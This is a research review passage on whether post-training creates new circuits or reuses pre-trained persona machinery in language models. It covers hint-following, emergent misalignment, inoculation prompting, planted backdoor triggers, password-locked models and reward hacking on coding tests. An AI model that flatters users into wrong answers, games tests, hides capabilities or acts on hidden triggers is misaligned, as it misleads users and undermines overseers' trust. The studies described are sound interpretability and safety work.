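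Later training can make a model depend less on a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* follows OLMo-2-1B through pre-training. From early in training, the model depended heavily on its circuit for identifying indirect objects, with a necessity score between 50% and 70%. After a final stage on 51 billion tokens of selected text, the score was 9% to 13%. The model may have spread the task over more components or developed a backup, and either would make ablation a less reliable test.

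Post-training can also add attention heads to a reasoning circuit. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares circuits before and after post-training and identifies "emergent" heads, which are part of the reasoning circuit only afterwards. These heads all existed in the model before post-training and may already have done a similar job more weakly.

### How 200 examples turned on a habit

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed a circuit through the stages of post-training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Models often abandon a correct answer when given such a hint, and a common explanation is that post-training teaches them to agree with users.

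In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers reset eight attention heads to the output those heads had produced without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the hint had changed, across four kinds of hint, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Most pre-trained models already followed hints when they read the questions as plain text, so the habit existed before post-training. In chat format, most of them rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so a hint had few correct answers to change. A comparison in chat format alone would therefore have suggested that post-training created the habit.

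Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's replies, none containing such hints. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Eight attention heads identified in Meta's chat version accounted for 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Even without fine-tuning, putting eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised the rate of following hints from 22% to 69%, on questions where a post-trained model followed the hint. In a separate test, the same dialogue without the chat roles had no such effect.

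The last stage of post-training made the models more susceptible to hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. This stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In two of the models, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. The swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. Most of the change therefore came from where these layers directed attention.

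These results fit the idea that training the Assistant changes when and how strongly the model uses an existing circuit. But following a hint is a disposition, and teaching a model a new skill may require more new circuitry.

### The argument from reuse

Marks and colleagues expect post-training to mostly adapt the network's existing machinery for simulating personas, because this is the simplest way to fit the training data. During pre-training, the network learns to model many people with different goals and circumstances, so the same machinery can support almost any combination of goals and beliefs. Post-training then uses conversations in which the Assistant behaves much as a helpful, knowledgeable person would. They suggest that deep learning probably favours adapting what already works, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates.

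The race between pathways supports part of this argument, because a circuit that already works leaves little error to train a replacement. But Marks and colleagues are asking whether an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from persona simulation at all. Their argument would still hold if the model had learned a planning circuit in pre-training that it used to simulate human experts but not villains, and post-training had reused that circuit for the Assistant.

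Tools for finding features in a pre-trained model usually also work on its post-trained version, which suggests that post-training reuses existing features. But reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of reused features.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked directly for features that only a post-trained model has. They compared the pre-trained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both models and gives each feature a separate direction in each. If a feature's direction in the pre-trained model has zero length, the feature appears to be new to the chat model.

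The usual way of training a crosscoder made many features look new in the fine-tuned model when they weren't. It could shrink a weak feature in the pre-trained model to zero, or represent the same concept through other features. With a different training rule, most of the apparently new features passed checks for these errors. They responded to inputs such as harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% were active mainly on the tokens that mark the structure of a chat.

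According to Marks and colleagues, these features made up less than 1% of the total, but a small number can have a large effect. Minder and colleagues added features from the chat model to the pre-trained model's middle-layer activity, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more chat-specific half of the features they tested removed 50% of the difference in predictions near the start of a reply, while adding the other half removed 6%.

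Over full replies, activity that the crosscoder could not explain accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. Minder and colleagues also could not tell whether a chat-specific feature was new or an old one that had become active in different situations. The small percentage therefore doesn't show that post-training adds little machinery. The new features that researchers have interpreted mostly concern how the Assistant treats users, and this experiment did not look for planning circuits.

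### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

If fine-tuning only elicits skills, the original model could already do everything the fine-tuned model does, under the right conditions. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new ciphers that are uncommon in pre-training text. But Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

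Both results make sense if fine-tuning can teach new skills but needs much more information to do so. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024), language models with 28 million and 125 million parameters learned chess from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples. Even with a million examples, they could not solve every problem that called for check or checkmate in one move. By comparison, about 200 examples were enough to make Llama follow hints in chat format.

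Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns. Before each training example, one records how many bits the model would need to encode the correct answer, which is low if the model considers that answer likely. One then subtracts the average number of bits that the fully trained model needs on new examples, and adds up the differences:

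excess description length = sum over all examples of (bits needed before training on the example − average bits needed by the final model)

Suppose two models start out needing 1 bit per answer and finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. If the first stays at 1 bit for ten examples and then drops to 0.1, its total excess over that final level is 10 × 0.9, or 9 bits. If the second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, its excess averages 0.45 bits per example and totals 450 bits. The first model probably had the skill already, because it reached the same level after far fewer examples.

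*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies this measure to tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example was sometimes enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance.

The measure is less helpful for uncommon characters. Donoway and colleagues point out that anything a model learns about rare inputs adds little to the average. If a character speaks in only one in 1,000 examples, the model could develop a new circuit for that character and the total would hardly change.

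### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning has become the main test case for the claim that post-training only elicits skills. Researchers often measure pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the pre-trained model catches up with the reinforcement-trained model when both get many attempts, training has probably raised the likelihood of solutions that the pre-trained model could already produce.

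*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved them in 23.5% of attempts on average, and it solved each one at least once within 64 attempts. The paper concludes that short training mainly elicits skills the model already has, and that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual questions, where the trained models' advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

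If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and reinforcement learning can't favour any of them, which helps explain these results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gets around this by giving the model a little help from a teacher on problems just beyond its reach, so that some attempts succeed and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models partway through pre-training and also finds gains that persist with 32 attempts.

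The clearest expansions in capability come from agents that use tools over many steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent's lead over the original model grew as both got more attempts. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained to search for information did better with two attempts than the original model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with 16.

A large gain in task success doesn't require a new reasoning circuit. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task in only 1.2% of attempts and has a 17% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. If training raises the success rate for each step to 98%, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* explains its result similarly. Training made the agent favour strategies it already had,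 and the improvement was mainly in how it combined the information it found.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close a model already is to solving the task. Marks and colleagues expect the case for pure elicitation to weaken as developers scale up post-training, but they had not noticed persona simulation becoming a worse guide to behaviour in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. New circuits are still most likely to be found in skills that take a lot of reinforcement learning. The tests of repeated attempts can't identify these circuits, however, because they measure only what a model achieves.

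### How much an adapter can hold

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how much training can change. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, the adapter adds 8,192 parameters to a matrix of about 16.8 million.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* that adapters store a couple of bits per trainable parameter. The table uses 2 bits per parameter to make a rough estimate for a hypothetical model with 224 matrices of this size, seven in each of 32 layers.

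| Rank | Parameters added to one matrix | Share of the matrix | Parameters in the whole adapter | Information stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | 1.8 million | 3.7 million bits |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% | 14.7 million | 29 million bits |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% | 117 million | 235 million bits |

By the earlier estimate, a planner with 10 million weights could take up to 36 million bits to specify. A rank-1 adapter could hold about a tenth of that, while a rank-64 adapter could hold several such planners. So an adapter's small share of the weights does not rule out a new reasoning circuit. (The estimate is crude, since Tan and colleagues found that capacity does not simply follow the number of parameters.)

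The rank of a fine-tuning change also limits what it can add. A rank-64 change reduces its input to 64 numbers before spreading them over the output, so it can add at most 64 independent signals at each matrix. A planner that had to pass 1,000 new numbers from layer to layer would not fit, whatever the total number of parameters. A planner that passed fewer new numbers, or that relied mostly on existing neurons, might fit.

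Fine-tuning can elicit a skill by changing very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 3,200 bits, far too little to specify a planner, so that part of the improvement must have come almost entirely from circuits the model already had. Recovering 95% of the improvement took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, about as many as a rank-1 or rank-2 adapter adds to a single matrix.

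Changing a personality trait also seems to require only a very low-rank change to a model's weights. In one project, researchers trained ten rank-64 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one to increase and one to reduce each of the Big Five traits. Each adapter changed its target trait more than the others, usually with little effect on knowledge and mathematics test scores. The adapters still worked well when the researchers reduced the rank to 1.

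Multiplying an adapter's changes by a larger number strengthened the trait, and multiplying them by −1 reversed it. Adding the adapter for low conscientiousness to the one for high extraversion produced a model with roughly both traits. In Gemma 3 27B, an adapter for low neuroticism reduced the model's expressions of frustration when it faced impossible problems. However, changing one trait also affected others, and strong or combined adapters could lower accuracy. Even an adapter meant to leave all five traits unchanged altered some behaviour, such as how often the model apologized after a user wrongly corrected it.

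Reversing the sign of a trait adapter reversed the trait, which is evidence that the adapters behaved more like signals to existing circuits than like new multi-step circuits. Suppose an adapter adds a new two-step pathway with weights a and b. The pathway's effect is ab, and multiplying both weights by −1 leaves it unchanged, because (−a)(−b) = ab. If the adapter instead adds only a signal of strength a, which an existing circuit with weight w uses, the effect is aw, and reversing the adapter changes it to −aw. The contrast is less exact in real networks because they are not linear.

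The project trained dispositions, which may require no new reasoning. Training an adapter on an unfamiliar skill would be harder, and *Bits That Count* finds that adapters' capacity limits predict when they will do worse than full fine-tuning. A rank-1 trait adapter very probably redirects existing circuits. A rank-64 adapter trained on a large amount of data for a new skill could plausibly contain a narrow reasoning circuit, especially if existing circuits handled part of the task.

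## When a character is trained only in a rare or marked context

A new skill is most likely to develop a circuit that only one character uses when only that character is trained on the skill. This happens when all the training examples share one set of instructions, come from one rare setting or contain a particular marker. In Saxe and colleagues' networks, a common pathway formed reliably when training covered roughly 40% of the possible combinations. Training a skill in only one character covers a far smaller share of the combinations of character and task.

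The new behaviour should spread to other characters if they share the parts that this training changes, and stay with the trained character if they don't. Researchers have observed both outcomes many times, but almost always for dispositions such as malice, flattery or a favourite word.

### Why containment is ambiguous

A behaviour can stay limited to one character even when every character uses the same circuit. Suppose the behaviour appears when the score a + b × s is high, where s is the strength of the trained character's persona signal, which is zero when any other character speaks. The weight a affects all characters, while b affects only the trained one.

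Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the score, so b moves s times as far as a does. When training has raised the character's score to 10, a equals 10/(1 + s²). Every other character's score has then risen to 5 if s = 1, but only to 1 if s = 3. The behaviour leaks much less when the signal is stronger, even though the circuit is the same.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

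The best-known case of leakage is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would write such replies. Someone who inserts security flaws into code unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general. The same reasoning applies to a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the late 19th century.

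In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of the misconduct. They found several features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misconduct most strongly. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

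Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report similar results for four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened features for the Assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models without that fine-tuning. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

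The misbehaving Assistant and the villains of pre-training text therefore share at least one influential feature. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) cites work in which a single rank-1 adapter, a very small change to the model, was enough to produce the misconduct. This suggests that the training mostly redirected existing circuits. But a feature for villainy is a persona signal, and two characters could share it and still plan with different circuits. The misconduct also spread mainly from one topic to another within the Assistant's own replies, which is weaker evidence of shared circuits than a spread between characters would be.

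### Habits that reach other speakers

The coin-toss test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 involves a second speaker, because the model chose the outcome the Assistant would like while writing the user's turn. The 88% figure for "heads" came from a single prompt, but Marks and colleagues repeated the test with every pairing of five liked and five disliked tasks, putting the liked task on each side of the coin in turn. The post-trained model favoured the preferred outcome across these 50 prompts.

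Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to continue a document titled as instructions for making anthrax, even though the text contained no conversation or Assistant. The model changed the subject every time.

Leakage could explain both results. The model may instead have learned to predict that events will turn out as the Assistant would like. In that case, the user in the coin-toss story has not acquired the Assistant's tastes, and the result is not evidence about what the two speakers share.

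Preferences could plausibly leak from one character to another if both represent them in a similar way. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests whether they do, using probes, which are simple readouts trained on a model's internal activity. For every pair of the seven personas, a probe trained to predict one persona's preferences among tasks also predicted the other's, and did so better than the similarity of their tastes could explain. However, the directions the probes used were only weakly aligned, so the personas may share only part of this representation.

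A harmless case of leakage reached millions of users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. The company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures while training this personality. "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response without that personality.

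OpenAI gave these rewards only under the Nerdy instructions, but the habit of mentioning goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without them. If mentions tripled under Nerdy, for example, they nearly tripled elsewhere too. A single change that made the word more likely for every character would produce this pattern if an existing signal already made it especially likely for Nerdy. A habit can therefore spread to other characters and still seem to belong to one. The habit could also spread because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

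### What determines how far a behaviour spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied leakage and containment together. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). They taught each behaviour to each model under 15 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), which gave 120 fine-tuned models.

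For each model, Zhao and colleagues measured narrowness, the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. They also measured how far each prompt moved the original model's activity from its default state. Behaviours stayed narrower when the training prompt moved the activity further, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They propose that a default persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes this persona affects behaviour under all of them.

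They then deliberately reduced the distance between a persona and the default. Before teaching any of the behaviours, they trained Qwen to respond to 8,000 ordinary web texts under a "Playful Mentor" prompt just as it would without one. When they later taught it reward hacking as the Playful Mentor, narrowness was −0.1 percentage points instead of 18.5. The behaviour was no longer confined to the persona, even though the preparatory training contained no reward hacking. A persona signal that feeds into a shared circuit explains this well, because the preparatory training had weakened that signal. The preparation might instead have moved the mentor onto the default persona's circuits, though ordinary web text seems unlikely to do that.

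Zhao and colleagues could also largely confine a trait to the prompt it was trained under. When they taught Qwen to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When they repeated the training with a penalty for any change in the model's default replies, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. The penalty required the default replies to stay the same, but it did not require a separate circuit.

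The researchers replaced the trained model's activity with the untrained model's, one layer at a time, to find where the behaviours depended on the prompt. Narrow behaviours depended more on activity at the system prompt's tokens, while broad ones depended more on activity at the tokens that open every Assistant reply. Both effects were strongest in the middle layers. The narrow behaviours therefore seem to rely on a signal that the model stores while reading the prompt, though the experiment does not show how later parts of the network use it.

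How far a persona spreads can also depend on which layers are trained. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a trained persona appeared inside and outside the subject area of its training. After a standard conversion of percentages to positions on a bell curve, the two rates, plotted against each other, fell roughly on a straight line. The line was similar for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, and training for longer or with larger steps mostly moved a model along it. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers made the line flatter, so the behaviour was still strong in its own area but spread less. One possible explanation is that the earlier layers contain more of what different situations have in common.

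### Keeping a trait behind a prompt

Developers can use containment to avoid unwanted side effects of training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed the same method in papers called *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave it out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model then applied both habits to unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

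The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code. A model trained on these examples still wrote insecure code without that instruction, but its broad misconduct almost disappeared.

They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less error for training to correct. Suppose the instruction alone raises the score in the earlier example from 0 to 8. Training then has to supply only the remaining 2 points, and with s = 1, only 1 point leaks to everyone else, compared with 5 before. In an experiment that supports this explanation, they taught a model that one named character writes in capitals and another speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on this knowledge worked as inoculations only after this training.

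On this account, inoculation keeps a trait from spreading because the model could already produce it on request and had little left to learn. Inoculation is therefore poor evidence that training builds separate circuits, and the model can still produce the trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. A behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during the inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did, although the evidence is only correlational.

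### Characters tied to a marker

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, reports a more sharply contained character. The researchers trained a model to adopt the persona of a notorious historical figure when the prompt contained a formatting marker. The model was broadly misaligned with the marker and behaved normally without it. Most of the training data was ordinary text without the marker, which might have taught the model to keep the persona separate from its normal behavior.

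Saxena tested whether that contrast was necessary by training three models only on harmful advice that always came with a marker. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, first without the marker and then with it.

| Subject of the harmful advice | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.0 / 22.8 | 0.2 / 13.0 | 1.0 / 12.2 |
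| Sport | 2.5 / 25.0 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 2.5 / 26.3 |
| Finance | 16.3 / 40.0 | 13.8 / 21.3 | 6.3 / 32.5 |

The marker alone did not reliably keep the harmful character separate. It contained the behavior almost completely in medicine, but in finance Llama's rate without the marker was about 65% of its rate with it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are so common in general knowledge that a model can't easily isolate harmful uses of them. In one test, rewording the marker reduced the effect by only about half, from 21.8% to between 10.0% and 11.2%.

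A character can become confined to certain contexts even when nobody deliberately adds a marker to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25.0% when the same questions required answers formatted like code. Some models still showed this split after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations. The researchers say these models have "conditional personas", which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the harmful training data.

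A character trained to appear only in a marked context can also appear outside it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine misconduct to prompts containing a specially created token. The model often still misbehaved when ordinary English synonyms replaced the token, or when an instruction negated it. The results varied widely between training runs, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only that token can activate the persona's circuits.

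### Inside a planted trigger

Three studies from 2026 look at the circuits behind triggered behaviour in Gaperon, a family of English and French models. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for responding to a trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing ordinary text in the same language. Three to six of the ten heads were the same, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 for random selection. Switching off the shared heads disrupted German both with and without the trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take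 over existing language components instead of forming new circuits.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) follows the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in early layers combine the words of the phrase into one signal, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that probes for French do not detect. For much of the way, these probes classify the text as English. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into French words, which accounts for about 63% of the effect. This layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

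So the trigger has its own detector and route, but it uses shared machinery to produce French. A persona that appears only with a marker could work the same way, with its own signal leading to a planner that all characters use. An experimenter who found only the signal might mistake it for a separate planner.

A feature that is active only when a model plays a villain may have little to do with what the villain does. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a model that switches to French after a trigger. Some features in the attention and MLP layers were active almost exclusively when the trigger was present, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Features in the residual stream gave much more control. In the best runs at one middle layer, suppressing them lowered the rate of French after the trigger by 79 percentage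 points, and activating one without the trigger made 95% of English prompts continue in French.

These models could write French without the trigger, so the trigger only had to activate that ability. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers work the same way. A skill the model learned only with a trigger present would be a harder test.

### When training does build parallel copies

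*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence, though it concerns vocabularies rather than characters. Like Schäfer and colleagues with their cloned languages, Howe and Wingate trained models on the same kind of text in several vocabularies with no tokens in common. Their models had 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, and they trained them for far longer than usual, on about 131 billion tokens.

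The models largely failed to combine what they learned across vocabularies. With eight vocabularies, a model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy as it did with one. Its final accuracy was also lower, which suggests that redundant copies were competing for capacity. Adding translations between vocabularies often didn't help, even though the models learned to translate almost perfectly.

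The problem disappeared when Howe and Wingate gave matching words in each vocabulary the same starting vectors, so a shared solution existed. Training from ordinary random starting weights did not find it. A network can therefore learn the same thing twice even when sharing would work better. In this experiment, however, the versions had no tokens in common. Two characters who both write English use the same tokens, which is close to the condition that removed the problem.

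### Does a skill taught to one character reach another?

No published experiment seems to have taught a new skill to one named character and then measured it in another. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning under a "Programmer" prompt. They measured its accuracy on programming problems under that prompt and three others, including one that forbade reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions. The last row adds the penalty for changing default replies.

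| Training | Programmer | No system prompt | Helpful assistant | Hacking forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.0 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 43.3 ± 2.4 | 43.3 ± 5.2 | 44.0 ± 5.5 |
| With the penalty | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 | 42.7 ± 1.2 | 44.9 ± 3.4 |

Accuracy rose by 7.4 points under the training prompt and by 6.0 and 4.7 points under two of the others. It did not rise without a system prompt, where the model had scored 43.3% before training, and after training all four scores were close to that figure. The gains under the other prompts could reflect transfer, but the model may only have stopped doing worse when given a system prompt, in which case it learned little that could transfer. The margins of error are also about as large as the gains, and a programmer and a helpful assistant differ little as characters.

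Inoculation experiments provide some further evidence. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained Qwen2 model entirely on programs that cheated by passing only the test shown in the prompt, under instructions that asked for this cheating. With two of the four instructions, the model later wrote more correct programs under a neutral prompt than it had before fine-tuning. They think the model learned from these examples to follow instructions and format code properly, while the cheating mostly didn't carry over to the neutral prompt. So a general skill can spread beyond a training context even when a disposition learned there mostly doesn't. However, the model probably nearly had these skills already, and the context was an instruction about cheating rather than a character.

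*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that when a model showed skills only in a marked context, a few good demonstrations were often enough to make it use them in other contexts. This would be expected if the marked context controlled access to a shared circuit. But these models had their skills before the researchers hid them, so the result may not apply to skills learned only in a marked context.

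The missing experiment would start with a skill the model lacks, such as playing an invented board game. Researchers would teach it only to the accountant, and train the schoolchild on other tasks so that both characters stay in use. They would then ask the schoolchild to choose moves from a fixed list, and say in the prompt that this child plays the game well. Otherwise the model might have the child play badly because children usually do.

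Suppose the accountant needed 100,000 examples to learn to choose good moves 80% of the time. If the schoolchild immediately did about as well, the two would almost certainly be using the same circuit. If the schoolchild played no better than before, the researchers would train that character too and count the examples it needed to catch up. If it needed only 50, that would point to a shared circuit gated by a persona signal. If it needed another 100,000, that would be the first good evidence of a reasoning circuit that belongs to one character. The researchers could then ablate the accountant's circuit to confirm that the schoolchild's play does not depend on it.
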